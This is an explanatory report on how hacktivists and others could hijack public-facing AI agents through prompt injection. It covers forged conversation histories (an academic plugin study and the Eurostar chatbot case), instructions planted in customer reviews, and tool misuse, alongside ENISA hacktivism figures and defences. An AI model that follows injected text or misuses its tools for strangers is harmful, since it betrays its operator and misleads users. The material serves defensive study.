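# Hacktivist attacks on public-facing AI agents

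## How public-facing AI agents work and why strangers can redirect them

A public-facing AI agent is a language-model system that strangers can interact with. It answers, acts or posts in the name of the organisation that deploys it, which is called its operator. Companies and governments use these agents to answer customers, change account details and write on social media.

Hacktivists attack or misuse computer systems mainly to advance a political or social cause. They may target an agent that speaks for an organisation they oppose, because they may be able to hijack it, which means getting it to say or do something for their own ends that the operator did not authorise. This can happen without a break-in, because the agent takes in text from strangers all day and text is sometimes enough to redirect it.

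### One message through the agent

In this invented example, a railway's drivers have begun a two-day strike. Half the trains are not running, the phone lines are full, and the railway's website has an AI support agent in a chat window. A passenger types that her Friday train is no longer on the timetable and asks whether she can get a refund.

The railway's software puts her question into a longer text, called the context, before sending it to the language model. The context opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The railway's system prompt might tell the model to be brief and polite, follow the refund policy and offer no opinion on the strike. The conversation so far comes next. A model retains nothing between replies, so many chat systems resend the whole exchange at every turn. The website chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator,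 worked this way, as Willing reported in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (2025).

The software may also search the railway's pages for relevant passages, such as the strike timetable and the refund rules, and paste them into the model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a general-purpose model answer from facts that were not in its training data. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) lists the same inputs for the chatbots that small businesses add to their websites: system prompt, message history and retrieved text.

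The model produces a response from all this, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If the passenger only wanted to know the rules, that response is the answer she sees. If she wants a refund, the model cannot issue it by itself, because it only produces text. The operator therefore provides tools, which are functions the agent can call to do things such as look up an order, change an email address or publish a post.

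OpenAI, in *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides a tool call into five steps. In the railway's case they run as follows:

1. The railway's software sends the model the passenger's message, together with a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model returns a request, in a fixed format, to look up her booking.
3. The railway's ordinary software runs the lookup.
4. The software sends the result back to the model: one ticket, paid in full, train cancelled.
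5. The model writes its reply, or requests another tool, which here would be the refund.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function), and feeds the result into the next prompt. This loop can continue for as long as the task requires.

The model therefore picks the tool and often fills in the details, while conventional code carries out the action. If that code has no check of its own, it will pay a refund the railway doesn't owe when someone tricks the model into requesting one. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in values that the application already has, such as an order number. For the railway, this would mean taking the booking number from the passenger's login rather than from the chat, where she could type someone else's.

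### Why a stranger's text can work as an instruction

A human reader can see that the system prompt is an order from the employer, the refund rules are reference material, and the passenger's message is a request. The model receives them all as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts as system, user or tool output, and model makers train their models to rank instructions by those labels. But the labels are themselves part of the text, and they don't reliably determine how the model treats each part. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that a passage's style counted for more than its label. Planted commands worked more often when the model represented them more strongly as the user's own words. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where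 this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

SQL injection is an older attack with a fix that language models lack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for nearly thirty years attackers have typed SQL commands into fields on web pages and found careless sites that ran them. Programmers prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving a blank for the visitor's input, which the database engine never treats as a command. This works because the engine already handles commands and data differently. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no comparable distinction, since inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". The post concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. This is an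 expert's judgement about how current models work, and it does not rule out a better design. NIST gives much the same cause, saying that generative models combine the data channel and the instruction channel.

David C prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers tricks into using them on his behalf. For example, a stranger can't issue railway refunds himself, but he might talk the railway's agent into issuing one he isn't owed. Programmers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a fix.

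OpenAI, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), compares an agent to a customer service worker who wants to act for the employer but hears all day from people who may be lying. The employer doesn't expect the worker to catch every lie, so it limits refunds. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception of people, more than blunt commands to ignore the rules. The comparison is useful for planning, but it overstates the similarity. A clerk who opens a complaint letter knows that it came from a customer, whatever its tone, while Ye and colleagues' measurements suggest that a model can lose track of where a text came from.

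*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, covers the August 2026 risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of large language models (LLMs) for the third year running, but it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers were trying.

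### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent. A supporter of the strike might use the railway's chat window to get the agent to discuss the dispute against the railway's instructions. He sees each reply at once and can reword any attempt that fails.

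In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's screening system then follows. Suppose the railway's station pages carry passenger comments, and the search that feeds the agent picks up those comments along with official notices. An instruction planted in one comment can then enter the context whenever anyone asks about that station. The attacker never has to open the chat window, and NIST points out that the person harmed is often the ordinary user. Kaya and colleagues found this kind of exposure in practice, with about 13% of the online shops they sampled exposing their chatbots to text from third parties.

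Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to cases in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. That suits a personal assistant, where the user needs protection. On the railway's website, the operator needs protection and the user is a stranger who could be the attacker, so this definition would leave out direct attacks by users. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats direct and indirect attacks as a single class, which is reasonable for a defender who designs the whole system. Staff investigating an incident will still want the distinction, because a direct attack leaves traces in the attacker's own conversation, while an indirect one leaves them in a document that nobody may have thought to check.

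### Jailbreaking and ordinary software flaws

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its maker's rules, for example the rule against helping to build a weapon. The programmer Simon Willison complained in a blog post that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the parties involved. A jailbreak sets a user against the company that provides the model. Prompt injection also involves the application's developer, whose instructions the attacker subverts. The text used to subvert them can look harmless in itself.

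This distinction matters for political attacks. A paragraph praising the striking drivers would break the railway's rule but normally none of the model maker's, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still write it. In practice, however, the categories overlap. NIST classifies jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack and notes that an attacker can use one to override a system prompt.

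Ordinary software flaws are mistakes in the code around the model, and programmers can correct them. Eurostar's chatbot had such flaws and was also vulnerable to prompt injection. The security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in it, which Willing traces to familiar failings of web security. Eurostar's servers did not consistently enforce the checks in the design, and they did not properly verify the identifiers of conversations and messages. After bypassing the faulty checks, the tester used prompt injection to make the model disclose its system prompt and the name of the underlying model, but no other customer's data. Eurostar fixed the flaws before the firm published them.

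Flaws can also be in a platform that many operators share. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), the security company Varonis found a critical vulnerability in Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build customer service chatbots. It could have let attackers take over conversations and trick customers into revealing sensitive information. Google patched the vulnerability, but no comparable single patch exists for prompt injection.

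### What an attacker gains depends on the deployment

The least powerful deployment is a website chat that only answers questions. Eurostar's seems to have been one. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that the company has maintained that the chatbot never had a connection to customer accounts or internal platforms. If the railway's agent is of this type, a direct attacker gets only private output, which is text that only the person chatting sees. He might get the agent to say that the drivers are right and the management is lying, and take a screenshot. He might also extract the system prompt, which would be awkward for the railway if it spells out what the agent must not admit about the strike. An indirect attacker can do more harm with the same chat, since the planted comment might lead the agent to tell other passengers that Saturday's trains are running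 when they are not.

If the railway's support agent can change accounts, an attacker could control what it does as well as what it says. David C says an attacker could do as much damage through the agent as with direct access to its tools. If the agent has a refund tool with no firm limit behind it, someone could drain money from the railway during the dispute. With other tools, an attacker could strand passengers by cancelling their bookings, or get into a manager's account by changing its email address. The risk depends on the checks in the ordinary software, and an agent that can reach only the logged-in passenger's bookings lets an attacker do much less. Ross Donald, who carried out the Eurostar test for Pen Test Partners, made a similar point in a blog post that Willing quotes, writing that "the bigger risk" begins once a chatbot can touch personal data or account details.

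The railway might also run a social media bot that replies to complaints about delays. Its one important tool is the ability to publish, and its posts are public output that everyone can see at once. Anyone on the platform can address the bot, and if it reads whole threads before replying, text in other people's posts can influence it too. A hijacked post supporting the strike would stay up under the railway's name until staff noticed and removed it, and by then passengers and journalists might have copied it. The effect is close to defacement, in which an attacker replaces the content of someone else's site or account with their own message, but here the attacker doesn't need the password.

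Such a bot may have no access to money or customer records, so a thief would be far more interested in the support agent. But someone who wants the public to read a message about the strike might well prefer the bot.

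## Who counts as a hacktivist, and whether AI agents suit hacktivist aims

Suppose the railway's social media bot posts that the striking drivers are right and the management is lying. The post would look the same whether the attacker was a supporter of the strike, a bored student, a security tester or a foreign intelligence officer. Only the supporter would be a hacktivist, because the term depends on the attacker's main motive.

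### Motive and its limits

Some definitions also require technical skill. Samuel's *Hacktivism and the Future of Political Participation* describes hacktivism as civil disobedience combined with the techniques of computer hackers. Delmas (2018), in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*, drops the hacking requirement and counts any principled online resistance that is unlawful or of disputed legality. She reasons that requiring hacking would make the organisers of a mass online protest hacktivists but not the people who joined it. Her definition fits attacks on AI agents better, because a person may be able to hijack an agent by typing ordinary sentences.

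Motive alone distinguishes hacktivism from several similar activities. A man who tricks the railway's agent into paying refunds he isn't owed is a thief, even if he also despises the management. A student who makes the agent write limericks about the chairman is doing it for amusement. The security firm that tested Eurostar's chatbot was looking for flaws so that Eurostar could fix them.

Covert influence campaigns are harder to distinguish from hacktivism because they are also politically motivated, but their methods differ. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), a yearly survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes a network called Green Cicada, which used about 5,000 AI-operated accounts on X to address Western European audiences in line with China's interests. A campaign like this depends on hiding who is speaking and need not attack any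 system. Hacktivists usually do attack a system, then claim the attack under a group's name so that the public connects it with their cause.

Motive alone doesn't distinguish hacktivists from state operatives. An intelligence officer who attacks a foreign railway is also advancing a political cause, but he acts on orders, whereas a hacktivist chooses to act. Classifying an attack therefore also requires knowing who directed it. Boutemeur and colleagues use "faketivism" for state-aligned groups that operate behind hacktivist personas. Their examples are Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which analysts link to the Russian state hacking group Sandworm, and CyberAv3ngers, which analysts link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

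### Mixed cases

The definition works best when applied to single operations, because a group's aims can change. KillSec began as a pro-Russian hacktivist brand and in June 2024 launched a platform for ransomware, malicious software used to lock or steal a victim's data for ransom. Its early political attacks count as hacktivism, while its later extortion counts as crime for profit.

Boutemeur and colleagues describe another group, FunkSec, as blending political messaging with extortion in the same campaign. The main motive should decide whether such a group counts as hacktivist. If the attackers would call off the attack for money, then money was probably the main motive, even if the ransom note is political. CyberVolk, a group aligned with Russian interests that has used and promoted several kinds of ransomware, is harder to classify. According to the same survey, hacktivists have taken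 up ransomware partly to fund themselves, and someone who extorts money to pay for a campaign does have a cause, though the victim may never find out how the money was spent.

Keymous+ fails the test more clearly. Boutemeur and colleagues list it among the most active hacktivist groups in Europe, but they also report an assessment that it is an opportunistic group for hire. An attacker who works for a fee is running a business, so only the customer could be a hacktivist. The survey's totals for hacktivism therefore probably include some attacks that a strict definition would exclude.

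The collective Anonymous mixes politics with mischief, and Delmas notes that many of its members are proud of being pranksters. Their choice of target is often better evidence of their motives than their tone. In Operation Payback, Anonymous attacked companies that had blocked donations to WikiLeaks, which is hard to explain as just a joke.

Even a group's own claims about its state links are unreliable. Z-Pentest Alliance, which attacks industrial control systems, has boasted of a connection to Sandworm, but Boutemeur and colleagues doubt it. A group may also include both hacktivists and people working for a state. Someone who lends a computer to a pro-Russian campaign out of conviction is a hacktivist, even if the organisers answer to a government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* reports the agency's view that hacktivists and state actors are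 getting harder to tell apart.

The railway's staff don't need to know an attacker's motive before they switch off a hijacked bot, but the motive affects what they should expect next. A thief would normally want the attack to stay unnoticed, while a hacktivist needs people to hear about it and may well time it for the first morning of the strike.

### Defacement, virtual sit-ins and stolen accounts

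Hacktivists were putting messages on other people's systems long before AI agents existed. Their oldest method is website defacement. In 1996, intruders protesting a law on indecent material online changed the title of the US Department of Justice's homepage to "Department of Injustice". They had to break into the web server first, but then everyone who visited the department's site saw their message.

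In 1998 the Electronic Disturbance Theater, a group of artists and activists, released FloodNet, a web tool that made a participant's browser reload a target page repeatedly. The group used it for "virtual sit-ins" in support of the Zapatista rebels in Mexico. These slowed the target without a break-in, and the effect grew as more people took part. FloodNet could also request pages that did not exist, with names such as "human_rights", so that the government's server would return an error message saying that no human rights were found. The joke is an early case of protesters getting an institution's own machine to produce their message.

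Like a virtual sit-in, a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack aims to flood a service with traffic from many machines so that others can't use it, but it doesn't need a crowd. Delmas describes how Anonymous assembled botnets, networks of infected computers that attackers control without the owners' consent. Other groups still recruit volunteers. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) runs a platform called DDoSia, through which supporters contribute their machines. In both cases, visitors see only a page that fails to load, so the group has to explain elsewhere that it was responsible and why.

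Account hijacking solves that problem because the attacker speaks through a channel that people already follow. On 23 April 2013, the Associated Press (AP) account on Twitter falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. AP staff had received a convincing phishing email less than an hour before the post. The Dow Jones index fell by about 140 points, or roughly 1%, within minutes, and S&P 500 companies briefly lost about $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered almost as quickly once AP and the White House denied the report.

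The tweet moved the market because it came from AP's real account, which traders had reason to trust, and some of them used programs that act on headlines automatically. It was odd as advocacy, since it didn't mention Syria, but the attackers caused disruption and got a great deal of publicity for their name. The next month Twitter introduced multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password less useful by requiring a second proof of identity. That check happens at login, so it would not stop someone from redirecting an AI agent that already has permission to post.

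### Whether a hijack could be civil disobedience

Activists have long defended some of these methods as civil disobedience, the principled lawbreaking associated with Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King. *Terrorism and Civil Disobedience*, by Mark Manion and Abby Goodrum, makes an early case for this view and credits groups such as the Electronic Disturbance Theater with using electronic civil disobedience for political causes. Manion and Goodrum argue by analogy that if protesters may occupy a government building to oppose laws that violate human rights, they may also intrude on a government network for the same reason.

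In *Hacking as Politically Motivated Civil Disobedience*, the philosopher Himma rejects the argument on two grounds. First, an act of civil disobedience is not necessarily right just because it contributes to political debate and the state may therefore have good reason not to punish it. Second, a DDoS attack on a large commercial site can cost millions of dollars and perhaps put people out of work, often for a cause on which society is deeply divided. Himma thinks it is wrong to act on a disputed view by imposing such losses on people who are not responsible for the policy in question. He would permit politically motivated intrusions that do no great harm to innocent people, but he presumes that DDoS attacks do cause such harm.

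According to Delmas, Himma defines civil disobedience as an open, knowing and non-violent breach of the law that protests against the law or draws attention to its injustice. To justify such an act online, hacktivists must also spare innocent third parties, be prepared to accept responsibility, and have a plausible and well-supported political agenda, and few real attacks meet all these conditions.

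Molly Sauter's *The Coming Swarm* (2014) defends DDoS actions as civil disobedience. Delmas classes this account as "inclusive", along with Kimberley Brownlee's. Brownlee defines civil disobedience as a deliberate breach of law that stems from steadfast personal commitment and communicates condemnation to a suitable audience. Her definition does not require the act to be public or non-violent. Inclusive accounts still treat civil disobedience as communication but relax many of the other requirements, so an anonymous protest can qualify.

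Delmas disagrees with both sides. She thinks Himma's conditions suit a nearly just society where people can march in the streets. Online, private firms own the places where people speak, so protesters have no lawful equivalent of standing outside a company's headquarters and little choice but to trespass. She also doubts that protesters owe respect to the authorities that govern the internet, which removes much of the case for requiring them to accept punishment. But she thinks the inclusive accounts stretch the term too far, since many hacktivists use infected computers, hide their names and have no wish to look civil. She would judge their acts under other headings, such as guerrilla communication, which disrupts or subverts an organisation's messages and includes defacement.

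Hijacking an AI agent could satisfy some of Himma's conditions. A supporter of the strike could log in to the railway's chat under her own name, get the agent to praise the drivers, publish the result, explain how she did it, and accept any penalty that followed. Passengers would suffer little harm. She might still fall outside his definition, which covers protest against the law, because her quarrel is with an employer.

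Openness is harder to satisfy when the hijacked agent posts in public. Nobody who saw the "Department of Injustice" defacement thought that the department had renamed itself, but a post in the railway's usual style, apologising to the drivers and admitting that the management lied, works only while readers believe that the railway wrote it. If the activist claims responsibility an hour later, the deception has already had its effect. She could avoid deceiving readers by having the post announce that supporters of the strike have taken over the bot. However, the post would then lose the railway's authority, which made the bot an attractive target, and would be much like a defacement.

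Delmas's category is more permissive. One of her examples is a fake Lufthansa website on which the activist network No Border advertised a "Deportation Class" with no round trips available. Like a hijacked bot, the site attributed statements to a company that had not made them, but most readers would have recognised the satire. Delmas argues that an illegal but harmless campaign like this needs only some political or artistic value to be justified. By that standard, hijacking a bot to post obvious satire might be justified, but using it to announce a false timetable would not be, because that would strand people. The hijacker would have to make the satire more obvious than No Border did, because the post would appear on the company's genuine account.

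### What ENISA's figures measure

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) counts hacktivist attacks on a larger scale than most bodies, and its two latest surveys seem at first to show hacktivism declining. Boutemeur and colleagues wrote the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, ENISA (2026) gives the percentages and *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the total number of incidents. The approximate counts in the table are those percentages multiplied by that total.

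| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| Hacktivist (2025) or ideology-driven (2026) | 79% (about 3,850) | 57.3% (about 4,730) |
| DDoS | 76.7% (about 3,740) | 51.3% (about 4,240) |
| Intrusions (2025) or unauthorised access (2026) | 17.8% (about 870) | 39.5% (about 3,260) |

The hacktivist share fell by more than twenty percentage points even though the number of hacktivist incidents rose. Most of the fall comes from the bottom row, where the count almost quadrupled. If ENISA started to record many more break-ins, the share of everything else would shrink even if hacktivists behaved as before.

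The rising count is not a reliable measure of activity either. Both periods include the first half of 2025, so many of the same attacks may appear in both. The labels also changed between editions, and "ideology-driven" could cover more than "hacktivist". According to ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, the 2026 data came from open sources and anonymised reports from member states and partners, much as in the previous edition. But ENISA used AI to help collect and process the data, which may have brought in more incidents. Boutemeur and colleagues warn that more reports of a threat can reflect the audience's interest in it rather than more frequent attacks. The two editions support the more limited conclusion that hacktivists, mainly through DDoS, accounted for a large part of recorded incidents in Europe throughout this time.

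Few of these attacks had much effect on the services they targeted. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, the announcement of the 2025 edition, reports that 2% of hacktivism incidents disrupted a service, which would be about 77 out of 3,850. The 2% is not a share of all 4,875 incidents, or of all DDoS attacks, some of which criminals used for extortion.

The survey refers to "explicitly confirmed" disruptions, so it may miss short outages that nobody confirmed. But many of the recorded attacks are the groups' own claims, and some may be exaggerated. NoName057(16) claimed more attacks than any other group and caused almost no confirmed outages. Boutemeur and colleagues think this supports the idea that its activity is partly an information operation, in which the announcement matters more than the outage.

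### The case for expecting attacks on AI agents

Groups that live by announcements might be expected to welcome a machine that will make one in their opponent's name. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Hacktivists prefer targets that are cheap to attack and visible to the public.
2. Public-facing AI agents are cheap to attack.
3. The public sees what an agent writes and attributes it to the operator.
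4. Hacktivists will therefore attack public-facing agents.

The evidence for the first step is good, especially on visibility. In the 2025 edition, DDoS made up 91.5% of hacktivist incidents, and government websites were the most common target. The timing was also political. NoName057(16) attacked Belgian election websites for seven days in a row after Belgium promised military equipment to Ukraine. Z-Pentest Alliance targets industrial controls, which is presumably harder than flooding a website, and publishes videos of its members tampering with them. Boutemeur and colleagues judge that the videos are meant to frighten people, since the reported operational effects were small. So some hacktivists will do harder work if it gives them something to show.

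The second step is only partly true. Anyone with a browser can try to hijack the railway's chat agent, but succeeding may take many attempts. Wording that works on one operator's agent may also fail on another's, because the models, system prompts and filters differ.

DDoS is probably cheaper still for a group that already has the machines. The group can switch from a ministry to a bank by changing the address, and it doesn't have to write prompts that manipulate an agent. Police have made DDoS attacks somewhat harder. In October 2024 authorities in 15 countries shut down 27 services that sold them, and a follow-up operation took six more offline in February 2025. Even so, nothing in the 2025 figures suggests that hacktivists were short of capacity, so cost alone gives them little reason to switch to attacking AI agents.

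Hacktivists might switch from DDoS attacks to hijacking to get their message across. A DDoS attack on the railway would take down its website, including the strike timetable that passengers need, and passengers would learn nothing from it about the drivers' grievances. A hijacked post could present the drivers' case in the railway's own name, which may be worth extra effort to someone who wants to be heard.

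The third step holds for a bot that posts publicly but not for most chat agents, whose output is private. The attacker can publish a screenshot, but it reaches his own audience, and people may suspect that he edited the image or coaxed the agent into saying it. Even a public post is attributed to the operator only briefly. Once the railway announces that someone has tampered with its bot, people treat the post as news about an attack rather than as the railway's statement. The AP tweet lost its credibility within minutes, although the publicity lasted much longer. That publicity may be enough for a hacktivist who wants attention, but one who wants passengers to believe a particular claim has less to gain.

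The fourth step does not follow from the first three, even if they are true, because they show only that agents would be suitable targets, and people leave many suitable targets alone. Hacktivists would also have to know how to hijack an agent and prefer doing so to methods they have already practised. The record so far suggests that few meet both conditions. Boutemeur and colleagues found that misuse of AI tools appeared to be more common than direct attempts to compromise AI systems. The pro-Iranian defacements of Instagram accounts in 2026 are among the few political cases on record that involve a public-facing agent.

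A lack of recorded hacktivist attacks on AI agents can be misleading. ENISA's 2025 breakdown of hacktivist incidents into DDoS, intrusions and data breaches adds up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for a hijacked agent, or even for a defacement. OWASP's explanation for the shortage of recorded prompt injection cases may also apply, but it is less convincing for hacktivists than for thieves. A thief who stole money through a support agent would keep quiet about it, and the victim might too, whereas a hacktivist who made a ministry's bot denounce the minister would want publicity. If such successes were common, the groups would probably be advertising them.

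The silence is much weaker evidence about failed attempts, which nobody has a reason to advertise, and about operators that have only recently let an agent post. The argument is therefore strongest for a narrow group of targets, namely bots that can publish to a large audience for an organisation already in a public dispute. The railway's social media bot belongs to that group during the strike, but its support chat mostly does not.

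## Ways an attacker can take over a public-facing agent

An attacker can hijack the railway's agent by typing to it like any other customer, altering the record of the conversation on its way to the model, planting text in content that the agent reads, or taking over the web page or account through which the railway runs it. These routes require different access and different remedies.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who sees the result | How long it lasts | What closes it |
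|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat | A customer's | The attacker, unless the agent posts publicly or can affect other people's accounts | One conversation, though a refund or a post outlasts it | No complete fix; limits on what the agent may do reduce the harm |
| The conversation record | A customer's, plus the skill to alter what the browser sends | Same as for the chat | One conversation, with the same exception | Keeping the record on the server, or verifying a signature on every message |
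| Content the agent reads | Permission to post where the agent reads | Anyone whose question brings up the planted text | Until someone removes the text and the agent's stored copy | Keeping outsiders' text away from the agent |
| The web page or account | A flaw in the page, or a stolen password or key | Staff, other customers or the public | Until the operator discovers the intrusion and ends it | Ordinary web and account security |

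### The chat

An attacker who types to the agent can do lasting harm to someone else if the agent's tools lack checks of their own, as Meta's account recovery tool did in the Instagram takeovers of 2026. But his messages arrive under the "user" label, which carries less weight with the model than the operator's "system" label. The model doesn't follow this ranking reliably, but he would still do better if his text arrived under the system label or the "assistant" label, which marks the agent's own replies.

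### The conversation record

Some chat software makes that possible because the customer's browser stores the conversation and resends it at every turn. If the server accepts it without checking, the customer can rewrite it. In the railway's chat, he could add an earlier reply in which the agent appears to agree to speak for the drivers, or a false instruction from the railway, and the model would respond as if the added text were real.

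Kaya and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked for this weakness in plugins, which are ready-made chatbots that website owners add to their pages. They searched the plugin marketplace for WordPress, the leading system for building websites, and got 116 results. They kept the seven that had at least 50 installations, provided a language-model chatbot, ran reliably in their test set-up and could draw on the site's own data. They found ten more through search engines and comparison articles, all commercial services that work on any website. They installed all 17 on a test site and examined the traffic between browser and server.

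They then searched the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of each plugin in the pages' code. They found 10,417 websites, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. When the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered questions. *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reported 20 plugins and 3,094 websites, but the paper's figures supersede these.

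Eight of the 17 plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites, accepted a conversation history from the browser without checking that it was genuine. All eight accepted forged replies from the agent, and seven also accepted forged system messages. The researchers tried this on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56% and a forged reply on 55%. At least one method worked on 219 sites (73%). Most of the system prompts were close copies of standard templates and contained nothing sensitive, so the test mainly indicates how easily an outsider could redirect these chatbots.

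Kaya and colleagues measured the effect using a simulated sales chatbot for a water-bottle shop, which they ran on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In separate attacks, they tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write computer code (which a sales assistant has no reason to do) and misuse a tool that notifies staff through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The table gives the attack success rate, or the share of attempts that succeeded, when the instructions arrived as a customer's message and when they arrived as a forged reply from the agent. The permissive system prompt set no firm limits, while the strict one included an instruction to do nothing outside the chatbot's role.

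| Goal | System prompt | Customer's message | Forged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Permissive | 28% | 41% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| | Strict, with a ban on coding | 1% | 42% |
| Write code | Permissive | 10% | 59% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| | Strict, with a ban on coding | 0% | 15% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Permissive | 37% | 48% |
| | Strict | 38% | 67% |
| | Strict, with a ban on coding | 37% | 71% |

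Only the five OpenAI models accepted forged system messages. Under the permissive prompt, these messages made the models write code in 98% of attempts, while customers' messages never did. Overall, the researchers estimate that forging the history makes it three to eight times easier to cause unintended behaviour such as writing code.

The strict prompts helped a lot against unrelated tasks but did not protect the notification tool. In the attack on that tool, the chatbot sent a malicious link to a channel the whole company could read. An activist could use the same weakness to show a slogan to every employee of the railway. When the researchers added rules against hijacking to the tool's own instructions, the attack's success rates fell by 40–75%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. But the missing check on the history is a flaw in ordinary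 software, so a better model would not fix it.

Eurostar's chatbot checked too little of each conversation. Messages that passed the content filter received a signature, a code that stops matching if someone alters the text. But Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, whose account Willing quotes, found that the server verified only the signature on the latest message. He could therefore alter earlier messages in his browser and send them with a harmless new question, and the model would treat them as genuine. Donald was a researcher working under Eurostar's policy for reporting flaws, not an attacker, though Eurostar at one point accused the researchers of blackmail. According to City AM, Pen Test Partners first reported the problems on 11 June 2025 and heard nothing for nearly a month, so a hacktivist who had found the same flaw would have had at least those weeks to use it.

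In *eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, who works on an open-source tool for testing language models, argues that most of what Donald found was not a vulnerability. The chatbot had no tools or privileged access, so bypassing its filter only let Donald steer the model with different text, and he did not show that he could reach another customer's data. Mldangelo adds that system prompts need not be secret, since some AI companies publish theirs.

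This is a fair assessment of the risk to other customers, but an operator in a political dispute may also need to explain how an embarrassing reply came about. None of the eight vulnerable plugins showed forged messages in the website owner's dashboard. If an activist published a reply praising the strike, the railway's staff might find that reply in their records but no trace of the forged message that produced it.

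The simplest fix is to keep the conversation on the server, so that the browser sends only the new message. If the browser has to store the conversation, the server can sign every message with a secret key and check every signature before passing anything to the model. The signature should also cover which conversation the message belongs to and its place in it, or an attacker could reuse a genuine message elsewhere.

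Kaya and colleagues reported the weakness to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024. The developer of the most popular plugin moved its message handling to the server by December. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable because some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, but it now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. The other developers did not reply or had not acted by the time of the paper. By the paper's counts, the seven unrepaired plugins were on about 5,700 websites in April 2025.

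### Content the agent reads

Protecting the record does not keep out text that the operator's own software brings in. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could automatically copy text from the operator's website for the chatbot to use, and all 15 included text that outsiders had written.

The researchers picked 100 online shops at random to check, without planting anything, whether this happened in practice. Thirty-six showed customer reviews, and the researchers asked those shops' chatbots questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots answered with details from the reviews. The true number may be higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers.

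Operators may struggle to trace an instruction planted in a review, because most of the affected plugins don't show which passages the chatbot retrieved. Deleting the review won't remove the instruction if the chatbot still has a stored copy.

How the software labels copied text also affects whether an attack succeeds. Seven plugins inserted the text as a system message, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the operator's instructions. In the simulated shop, a planted comment told the chatbot to search for a competitor's bottles and show customers the results. The attack succeeded least often when the software labelled the comment as tool output, and up to five times as often with other methods. Even with the tool label and a strict system prompt, about 5–10% of attempts succeeded.

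Leaving out outsiders' text altogether is safer. Kaya and colleagues built a program, UGCBuster, that uses a language model to find the parts of a page that hold reviews and comments, so that the operator can exclude them. On ten real shops it found the right parts with only one false alarm, at about five cents a page. The railway could do the same with the passenger comments on its station pages. Its agent could not then pass on a passenger's warning about a broken lift, but that seems acceptable during a strike.

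Operators also use page text to steer their own agents. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) describes 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of WhatsApp's 545 help pages. Redact, a company that sells data-deletion software, found them in the pages' code. WhatsApp said they were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the public pages. Most were routine, such as instructions for clearing up words that people confuse. But one instructed the chatbot not to refer users who could no longer delete their accounts to a privacy regulator, although WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells users they may complain to one. Another instructed it not to cite privacy laws once a user had mentioned legal action.

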